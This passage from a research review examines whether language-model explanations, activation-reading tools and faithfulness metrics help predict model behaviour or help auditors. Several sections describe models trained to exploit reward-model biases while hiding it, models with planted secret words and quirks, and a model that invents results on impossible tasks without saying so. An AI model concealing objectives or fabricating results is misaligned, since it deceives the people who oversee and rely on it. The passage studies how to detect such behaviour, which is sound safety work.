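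To check whether any sensible explanation would work as well, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. It went from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. About nine tenths of the gain therefore remained when the explanation came from a model that was explaining its own answer and had no information about the model being predicted.

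Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own decisions, but one of their examples suggests a simpler possibility. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low salary, junior position, age and education. When the record was changed to show a longer tenure and more education, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's. The models may just associate different factors with quitting, and use those associations both to answer and to explain. Their explanations would then be informative even if the models could not observe their own reasoning.

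The last column of the table gives the rate of what the researchers call highly misleading explanations. The name is a little too strong, because the definition only requires all five observers to be wrong after reading the explanation. Some might have been wrong without it, and some of the model's answers may have been random departures from its usual one. Still, a rate of 6–8% for the larger models is a serious problem for anyone who relies on single explanations. In the income records, changing a person's education made these failures more common, but changing a sensitive trait (sex, race or age) did not.

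### Predicting the effect of an edit

Medical and employment records are orderly, and people already know which features are likely to matter. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for behaviour with less obvious causes. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The explained model answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
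2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags unexpected behaviour, and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's account of the cause.

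In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max" and then adds "min", so "max" is not the maximum. Gemma misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

The researchers turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They discard claims in between, where chance could decide the label. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the agent had considered each one plausible enough to test. The labels come from measurements, so they don't depend on whether the agent understood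 the behaviour.

The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim and gave a probability that the claim was true. In the other conditions it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the explained model's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, such as what the explained model is thinking about in a given passage.
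- A natural language autoencoder describes activations in prose.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the labels of the most active features.

The table shows AUROC results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, including repeats with two other observers. AUROC is the chance that the observer gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
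|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer predict the model, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result held for a second model, Qwen3-8B, for different numbers of tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The finding is more credible because several of the researchers had helped develop activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want these tools to fail.

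The observers did use the tools. For example, Gemma explained a strange expression in some code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization. The descriptions of its activations repeated this idea without mentioning the surrounding code, so the observer correctly concluded that Gemma would give the same explanation if it saw the expression alone. In another case, Gemma chose the Twitch channel "xqc" for a request that named no channel. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the observer decided that Gemma had picked a celebrity. But Gemma had copied a default value from an unrelated part of the prompt, and the observer had noticed this when it read only the conversation.

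Gains on some claims and losses on others roughly cancelled out. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions raised Opus's accuracy from 74% to 81% on false claims but lowered it from 73% to 63% on true ones, because they made Opus more inclined to think that an edit would not matter. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the true claims in a sample of 479.

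### Why one study found a gain and the other did not

The two results seem to conflict partly because the main CHIVE experiment tested tools that read activations, whereas Mayne and colleagues tested what models write about themselves. But Karvonen and colleagues also tested self-explanations. They asked Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model to explain their behavior and gave the replies to five observers, but the replies did not improve the observers' predictions.

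The difference in results comes mostly from the tasks. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, and its explanations had an NSG of 29.2% on the patient records. Each record has about ten features, so a sentence about which ones matter helps the observer a good deal in predicting the model's answer for the next patient. CHIVE selects surprising behaviour, so the usual reasons are likely to be wrong. A model can explain its ordinary judgements fairly well and still fail to identify the causes of its odd mistakes. When Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. After the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

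The baselines also differ. In the CHIVE tests, the observer reads a long conversation that often contains clues to the cause, so an explanation helps only if it adds something a careful reader would miss. However, observer strength cannot fully account for the results, because the models' ordinary self-explanations did not help the weaker observers either.

The studies also reach different conclusions about privileged self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the effects of edits on its own behaviour, and trained a Llama model on the same data about Qwen. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. This is compatible with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, because the outside models in their study explained their own answers and had no examples of the explained model's behaviour, while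 Llama was trained on nearly 24,000 examples of Qwen's. With enough training on another model's behaviour, a model may predict it as well as that model can.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

A false explanation can lead to correct predictions. Suppose a job applicant gives only her initials, and the only sign of her gender is that she captains a women's rowing club. The hiring model favours women, but its explanation attributes her score to her leadership. An observer who believes this will correctly predict a lower score if she removes the club from her application. Changing the women's club to a men's club would expose the error, because the observer would expect the same score and it would fall. More follow-up questions help only if the stated reason and the real one imply different scores for some of them.

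Observers can also predict correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models explanations of a text classifier and had them predict its output for new texts. The classifier was wrong about half of the chosen texts, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers who knew only the class names scored above 0.7, because they were solving the task themselves and making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations, whether concepts, word scores or prose, changed their predictions very little. Two methods both scored 0.712, although for the class "dentist" one offered a concept built on words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while the other offered "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the class.

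Replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" stops observers from solving the task directly, but brings back label leakage. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that gave each class's real name as its only "concept". It contained no information about the classifier, yet it scored higher than every real method. They recommend including such a dummy in any test that hides class names, and using tasks that observers cannot easily solve alone. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger observers might make better use of explanations.

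Mayne and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this shortcut because it subtracts what the observer could predict without the explanation. It then uses explanations from other models to measure how much of the remaining gain comes from general information.

### Different observers, different questions

An explanation's score depends on the observer as well as the explanation. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest observers by about 5 percentage points and that of the other three by 11 to 12. Normalizing by each observer's errors narrows this difference but does not remove it, since the explanations corrected about a quarter of the stronger observers' errors and a third of the others'. All five observers still ranked the 18 models similarly. Poché and colleagues' results were less consistent, with explanations slightly helping three of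 their observers but not Llama-3.1-8B.

Training the observer creates a further risk, because it can learn to use signals that a person would never notice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model with the same architecture as the explained model to predict that model's outputs from various explanations. If a method highlighted punctuation whenever the explained model was wrong, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented example, a trained observer's predictions would soon improve. Hong and Roth also trained small models on explanations, and found that the attributions that most helped an observer who simply read them often weren't the ones that helped in training.

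The choice of questions matters as much. For Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell as the new record differed from the original in more features. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague or tangled causes from their main test. This filtering could have hidden a benefit from the tools, but the result was the same across the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma. Chen and colleagues suggest that the people who use a model should decide which questions matter to them. A recruiter, for example, needs predictions about people who might really apply, even if an explanation does badly on more unusual cases.

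### True descriptions that predict nothing

A description can be accurate and still fail a prediction test. For example, a model might represent the thought that it is being tested and then answer exactly as it would have otherwise. A description that reports this thought would be accurate but would not help anyone predict the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues also let their observers read activations but not change them, because changing an activation comes close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This excluded steering, which provided some of the best evidence for natural language autoencoders. The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where investigators look for a behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model. Such training often leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. In CHIVE, however, the possible causes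 are already in the prompt, and the observer has to work out which one matters.

The researchers concede that their task has no direct use, since anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead. They defend it as a stand-in for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model's response. They argue that a tool that fails to identify known causes deserves less trust when the causes are unknown. This argument seems right for claims about causes, but it is weaker for claims about what an activation contains, which the CHIVE labels do not test.

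Another defence of these tools is that they suggest hypotheses for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which a natural language autoencoder had pointed to a cause, including the planned rhyme and the sum with the wrong tool result. They described only the behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, which both predate the autoencoder paper, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, each model included the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For behaviour like this, finding out which cause is true is harder than thinking of plausible ones.

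## Whether explanations help people and auditors do their work

An explanation is useful to people to the extent that they do their job better with it than without it. That job is rarely to predict a model's output. A recruiter wants to hire well, a doctor wants the right diagnosis, and an auditor wants to know whether a model has a goal its developers did not intend. Researchers have to define performance for each task, and the definition can determine the result. In a hypothetical example, a recruiter reviews 100 yes-or-no verdicts from a hiring model, 80 of them right, and accepts or overturns each one.

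| What the recruiter sees | Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | Wrong verdicts overturned (of 20) | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Verdict with a fluent explanation | 76 | 2 | 78 |

The explanation improves the final decisions by 4 points, but the recruiter now misses 18 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 10. Accepting a model's wrong answers is called overreliance. If the recruiter's task is to catch mistakes, the explanation makes the recruiter worse at it. Accepting every verdict without checking it would have given 80 correct decisions, so a gain in accuracy does not show that anyone used the explanation well.

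Satisfaction ratings would not show this, since the recruiter may like the explanations and feel more confident anyway. Usefulness is also separate from faithfulness, so an experiment can vary how faithful the explanations are and measure how useful they are. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predict how a simulated AI will classify a graph, using a heat map meant to show which parts of the graph determine its answer. The researchers chose those parts, so they could set the heat map's overlap with them at 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

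### People working with concept scores

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, gave people a concept bottleneck model as a second opinion. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs, with help from a model that scored 22 clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". In a second study, 104 lay people played blackjack with help from a model that recognised the cards and recommended a move. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also saw the concept scores, and some could change a score with a slider and see the recommendation update.

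The explanations made people agree with the model more often, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. A doctor who always agreed with the model would have been right on 70% of the skin photographs. Being able to change the scores had about the same effect on accuracy as only seeing them, but it often increased trust in the model, sometimes when that trust was not warranted.

These explanations were faithful in one important respect, because the model computed its answer only from the concept scores. They still did not measurably help the people who used them. With only twelve doctors, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it does not support the assumption that a faithful explanation will improve decisions.

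One reason may be that moving the sliders rarely changed the model's answer. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes to concept scores altered the diagnosis, and only 29 of the card players' 243 changes altered the recommended move. People therefore had to experiment repeatedly to learn which concepts mattered, and five of the twelve doctors never tried. Furby and colleagues also found that the model reached its decisions differently from the participants.

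Long lists of concepts are another obstacle. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred to see no more than 32 concepts. This preference doesn't show how many concepts people can use. It also conflicts with completeness, since a short list may leave out much of what the model relies on.

In the studies that Furby and colleagues review, people sometimes favoured concept-based explanations over other kinds and sometimes did not. Concepts did worse when the task was to discover a bias or predict the model's output. In their own study, doctors who also had heat maps made 11 changes to the concept scores, compared with 82 by those without. Only seven doctors made any changes, so one or two of them may account for the difference.

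Concepts have been more useful when people could add information the model lacked. In one study that Furby and colleagues describe, users of a document recommender edited its concept scores and improved its accuracy by 20–47%. The users knew their own interests, whereas a doctor judging a photograph has roughly the same information as the model. In another study, people chose which concepts to delete from a model whose data had changed since training. Their choices worked better than random deletion and only slightly worse than retraining.

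### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In an image-labelling study that Furby and colleagues also review, participants relied too much on the model, often agreeing with it whether or not it was right. Letting them direct the model to part of the image did not improve their accuracy, which was 72.7%, compared with 73.6% for those who saw fixed predictions.

The results were better for a system that answers questions about documents and highlights the evidence. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), participants reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones and could usually find the right answer from the explanation alone. This task suits explanations unusually well because anyone can check a date or a total once they know where to look, whereas looking at the words "eight years" doesn't let anyone check the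 verdict on Clara. The researchers also conclude that the explanations did not cause blind trust, but their evidence is that participants said they would double-check the answers. People may check less than they say they would, especially when busy.

Free text gives readers less to check, and its plausibility, as Chen and colleagues found, is no guide to whether it will mislead them.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in prose. The explanations helped weak observers predict the model but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The observers were language models, so this is only indirect evidence about people. It does suggest that skilled readers can lose more by relying on a fluent explanation, because their own judgement would have been better. To measure overreliance directly, an experiment has to show people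 both right and wrong answers, with and without explanations, and count how many wrong ones they accept.

### Explanations as examples for a model

Models can also use explanations to do tasks. In-context learning means putting a few solved examples in a model's prompt instead of training it. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding an explanation to each example improves the model's answers to new questions. They tested four models, giving each one prompts with six examples, all questions that the same model had previously got wrong.

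The explanations came from the model itself, from GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, or, for two of the tasks, from people. Each explanation supported the correct answer, but the model had originally given a different one, so none of them could be a faithful account of its original answer. The table shows average accuracy over the four models.

| Task | Examples only | With self-explanations | With GPT-4o-mini's explanations | With o3-mini's explanations |
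|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense quiz | 79.1% | 75.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 72.4% | 71.1% | 70.1% | 60.8% |
| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| Causes in short stories | 61.9% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 65.4% |
| School maths problems | 72.4% | 69.0% | 76.8% | 76.5% |

GPT-4o-mini's explanations improved accuracy on five of the six tasks, so an explanation can be useful without describing the model. Most of the gain came from the sarcasm and logic tasks. o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy on the sentence pairs by nearly 12 points. Human explanations made little difference to accuracy on the sentence pairs (72.6%) and slightly lowered it on the quiz (77.3%).

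Part of the gain may come from the model writing out its own reasoning, which can help by itself, because the prompts with explanations also ask the model to write one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without any examples gave 75.2% accuracy on sarcasm and 80.6% on logic. The content of the explanations also matters. Replacing each explanation with one written for a different question from the same dataset lowered average accuracy by about 10 points for GPT-4o-mini's explanations and 6 points for o3-mini's.

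Dhaini and colleagues then asked whether more faithful self-explanations are more useful. They ranked the explanations with two automatic measures, which often disagree. One counts an explanation as faithful if editing it to support a different answer makes the model switch to that answer. The other averages three similar tests. Compared with randomly chosen explanations, the most faithful ones raised accuracy by about 1 point under either measure, and the least faithful lowered it by about 4.

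These averages combine very different results across tasks. The explanations rated least faithful by the editing measure lowered accuracy on the maths problems by 38 points. On the other five tasks, they raised it by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 1.1 points for the most faithful ones. The explanations rated least faithful by the other measure lowered accuracy on those five tasks by 3.2 points. Choosing different explanations also meant choosing different example questions, which alone could have affected the results. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that choosing more faithful explanations will improve performance in general.

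### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes the original auditing game, in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues adapted the game for AI agents to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive of pleasing reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It was first trained on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

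The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could always talk to the target and, depending on the condition, could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search tool for the training data. To win, the agent had to establish in its report that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not just list the target's odd habits. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and then found descriptions of the target's activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

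| Training data the agent could search | With an NLA | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% without an NLA | No reliable benefit |
| First-stage documents only | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable benefit |
| All training data | Won more often than without an NLA | No reliable benefit |

The percentages come from Anthropic's announcement, in which the company calls the game a toy model and urges caution. The condition without training data matters most, since in a real case the relevant data may be very rare or may not exist. Earlier tools had worked mainly by leading the auditor to the training documents. With an NLA, the agents sometimes succeeded without those documents, but they still failed at least 85% of the time. The NLA also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

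The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work on this target had found a feature for reward-model bias, an advantage that a real auditor would lack. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer referred to some of the individual biases but not to reward models.

The winning descriptions may also have mentioned reward models because of the verbalizer's own training, not because of what the activation contained. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the invented Oxford study. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to settle this. An auditor may not care about the difference, since either source reveals the hidden motive, but the description is faithful to the activation only if its content came from there.

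An agent can also fail to use evidence that a tool finds. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and reports a gap between the evidence that tools find and the evidence that agents use successfully. The raw output of sparse autoencoders and activation oracles was too long and noisy for the agents, so the researchers had to add several stages of filtering. A poor result in an auditing game may therefore reflect how a tool presents its findings as much as the findings themselves.

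### Smaller tests, and scores that fall with training

A full audit tests the agent and the tool together. Bazzani and Mossing designed narrower tests of NLAs, using the small model Qwen3-8B.

The researchers tested for latent knowledge by checking whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal things the model has picked up from a text but cannot report. They chose the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing in English, and asked Qwen about each in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both read only the text, so an auditor with access to a stronger model could often skip the NLA, but not when the audited model is the strongest one available.

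In the test of hint influence, Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen gives that answer, it may have followed the square or it may have made the same mistake anyway, so the researchers remove the square and ask again to find out which. A judge then reads a description of Qwen's activation at the last square and estimates the probability that the hint influenced the answer.

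The fabrication test gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken or information was missing. The researchers kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented a result without admitting it, then checked whether the descriptions revealed this with phrases such as "mock license records". Descriptions of honest transcripts falsely indicated fabrication only about 1% of the time, but the results varied too much between training runs to compare different NLAs.

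Every test score they tracked over training improved greatly during the first 100 of 500 rounds. After that the scores diverged, while reconstruction of the activations kept improving:

| Test | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Finding a secret word that a model was trained to hide | Mostly kept improving |
| Noticing a concept that researchers had added to the activations | Mostly kept improving |
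| Hint influence, age of a blog's author | Little change |
| Period of a book, method used for a maths problem | Fell |

Bazzani and Mossing suggest a separate reason for each pattern. Activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without a hint, in which case no amount of training would help. The period of a book is probably in the activations, but mentioning it may help reconstruction less than quoting the text does, so with longer training the descriptions stop mentioning it. A developer who wants an NLA for auditing should therefore decide when to stop training by testing it on auditing tasks, not by its reconstruction score.

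The best way to apply an NLA also depends on what the auditor is looking for. Describing every activation in a long transcript takes too much compute, so the researchers tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Averaging made fabrications easier to find, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, but it made secret words harder to find because they show up mainly at the start of the model's reply. An auditor who does not yet know what is wrong cannot choose the right length in advance.

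### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Researchers deliberately trained models to have the hidden objective and the secret words. Critics object that such training leaves unusually clear traces, so tools do better in these tests than they would on behaviour that arose naturally.

There is good evidence that explanations help auditors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 narrowly finetuned models with their original models. An agent given the differences in their activations, even on unrelated text, worked out the purpose of the finetuning much better than it could by questioning the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe an even simpler way to find secret words, by looking for concepts that are active at the start of a reply but absent from the conversation. That method cannot find a cause that is already in the prompt, as in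 the CHIVE tests, where no tool helped. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this as an open problem.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used. An investigator with an activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers, and only 10.8% of the time when the quirk was built into the model's original training. This last method is probably closest to how an unwanted preference would arise by accident.

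Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that researchers had trained to follow a secret rule about which cars to buy. The training had also taught them to answer only "yes" or "no", and one gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models with a method that did less damage to their general abilities. The logit lens, a simple tool that translates activations into words, improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most. It also worked better on the less damaged of 19 models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, where its success had a correlation of 0.76 with the model's score on a general knowledge test.

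The objection is therefore right that success on planted models is a poor guide to success on natural behaviour, but tests on planted models can understate the tools' performance as well as overstate it. The 12–15% win rate applies to one model, trained in one way. The comparison between NLAs and sparse autoencoders may not hold elsewhere either, because Szablewski and colleagues found that different training methods made a quirk easy to detect for different tools. Planted models are most realistic when the concern is that someone has deliberately trained a behaviour into a model, since the researchers did the same.

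NLAs have had one notable success with behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to messages written in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, often before anything in the message suggested it. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

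However, this was one of the four causes that older Claude models could usually guess in Karvonen and colleagues' test, so developers could probably have thought to check the data without an NLA. The descriptions may still have led them to check sooner, but a single case without a comparison group cannot show how much time this saved.

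## How the metrics themselves have been tested

To test a faithfulness metric, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. They don't know this for explanations of ordinary models, which is why they need the metrics. So they have made explanations that are almost certainly bad, or altered a model so that they know the reason for its answer.

### Real attributions against random ones

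For feature attributions, it is easy to make a bad explanation by giving every word a random score. Chan and colleagues, who had found two metrics in conflict over one film review, used random scores as their unfaithful case. Their faithful case was a set of real attributions from LIME, from gradients and from deleting one word at a time. They defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

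$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v).$$

Here $u\succ v$ means explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means metric $F$ gives $u$ the better score. If a metric gives the real attribution the better score in 770 of 1,000 pairs, its diagnosticity is 0.77.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attribution might be no more faithful than a random one. They prove that if the probability of this is below $\varepsilon$, the estimate is wrong by less than $\varepsilon$. For example, if this might happen in up to one in ten pairs of real and random attributions, the true value behind an estimate of 0.77 could be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.87.

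The table gives average results for the language model BERT on three datasets, with 8,000 pairs each. The last column is the average number of times the model has to run to score one explanation.

| Metric | Diagnosticity | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.77 | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 0.74 | 5 |
| Monotonicity (whether the probability rises as more important words are added) | 0.73 | 87 |
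| Share of top words to delete before the label changes | 0.68 | 39 |
| Correlation between each word's score and the effect of deleting it | 0.67 | 87 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the label | 0.08 | 1 |

The last metric scores so low because deleting one word rarely changes the label. Most pairs therefore tie, and a tie counts as a failure.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are fast and comparatively diagnostic. But in nearly a quarter of pairs, even comprehensiveness did not score the real attribution above the random one. The comparison also favours metrics that delete words, since some of the "faithful" attributions came from deleting words too. Researchers mostly use these metrics to choose between two serious attribution methods, which is harder than telling either from random numbers.

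### Two models with the same answer and different reasons

Random text won't work as the unfaithful case for free-text explanations. A metric could reject a string of random words because it is nonsense, without being able to recognise a sensible explanation that is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore make both explanations sensible and change the model instead. They call their method Causal Diagnosticity. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", it works like this:

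1. Edit one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and edit another copy so that it treats London as the capital.
2. Both copies should now answer "No", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation for each copy. One justifies the "No" by naming Berlin as the capital, and the other by naming London.
4. Use the metric to score both explanations for the Berlin model. The Berlin explanation should get the higher score.

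If $M$ is the edited model, $e$ the explanation that matches it and $e'$ the one that matches the other copy, the metric's score over a set $Z$ of such pairs is

$$D(F)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(e,e')\in Z}\mathbf 1\big[F(e;M)>F(e';M)\big].$$

A metric that guesses would score 0.5. The researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves, or had a language model write them, because a model's own explanation might not mention the edited fact. They used four tasks:

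- **Fact-checking.** "Is Rihanna a singer?" One copy treats her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer.
- **Analogy.** "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country?" One copy can use the fact that both cities are capitals. In the other, Paris is no longer a capital, so only the fact that each city is in its country still works.
- **Counting.** "How many of countertop, grape and kiwifruit are fruits?" The answer is two in both copies, but one of them counts the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture.
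- **Multi-step reasoning.** "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?" Genghis Khan has seven children in one copy and eleven in the other, and both numbers exceed Caesar's three.

The evaluation covered seven metrics: the counterfactual test of Atanasova and colleagues, simulatability, CC-SHAP, and four tests that cut short, reword, corrupt or blank out a chain of thought. Each table cell gives the score for Qwen-2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

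| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Early answering | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
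| Adding mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

The counterfactual test scored 0 in every case, and simulatability never scored above 0.08. No metric was significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, but it was significantly better than guessing in only five of the eight cases. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the metrics often fail to beat a random baseline. They recommend that designers of new metrics check diagnosticity first and use continuous scores instead of yes-or-no ones.

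### What the low scores mean

The scores near zero make yes-or-no metrics look worse than they are, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and these metrics give both members of most pairs the same verdict. A metric that separated only 4 pairs in 100 and got all 4 right would score 0.04, while a coin toss would score about 0.5. Switching to a yes-or-no version of the filler-token test lowered its score for Qwen on fact-checking from 0.82 to 0.01. The advantage of continuous scores therefore comes partly from the counting rule. Counting each tie as half a success would give a fairer comparison.

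Scores well below 0.5 are a more serious problem, because they mean that a metric regularly gives the wrong explanation the better score. The filler-token test scored 0.28 for Gemma on fact-checking. This may be because the test gives a high score to any explanation that changes the answer's probability a lot, whether up or down. Suppose the Berlin model answers "No" with a probability of 0.95 when dots replace the explanation, 0.97 with the Berlin explanation, and 0.80 with the London one, which contradicts the information stored in the model. Replacing the Berlin explanation with dots changes the probability by 0.02, and replacing the London explanation changes it by 0.15, so the London explanation gets the better score.

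The paraphrasing test gives higher scores to smaller changes, so it should do well when a contradictory explanation makes the answer unstable. Results for larger models fit this account. On the counting task, the paraphrasing test's score rose from 0.74 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.94 with the 72-billion-parameter one, while the filler-token test's score fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

The results also depend on the editing method. In the main experiments, the "edit" was a new fact placed in the prompt with an instruction to use it, so the matching explanation largely repeated a sentence the model had just read. Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. With MEMIT, the two best results on fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.82 to 0.46 for the filler-token test and from 0.75 to 0.48 for early answering.

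On fact-checking, the metrics' scores under the two editing methods have a correlation of 0.91, which the researchers report as close agreement. This correlation depends on including simulatability and the counterfactual test, which score near zero under both methods. Without those two metrics, the correlation is −0.37.

Some edits also failed. An edited model should assign a higher probability to the explanation that matches its edit than to the other one. This nearly always happened on fact-checking, but less than half the time on the analogies, probably because facts about famous capitals are hard to override. CC-SHAP's score of 0.94 on the analogies is therefore not good evidence that the metric works.

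### Using experts' explanations as the answer key

Researchers can also compare explanations with ones that experts have published, rather than constructing a known reason. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, examined this approach for explanations of a network's parts. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 ran experiments on parts of language models and described what each part does in tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Another model compared these descriptions with those in six earlier analyses. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers.

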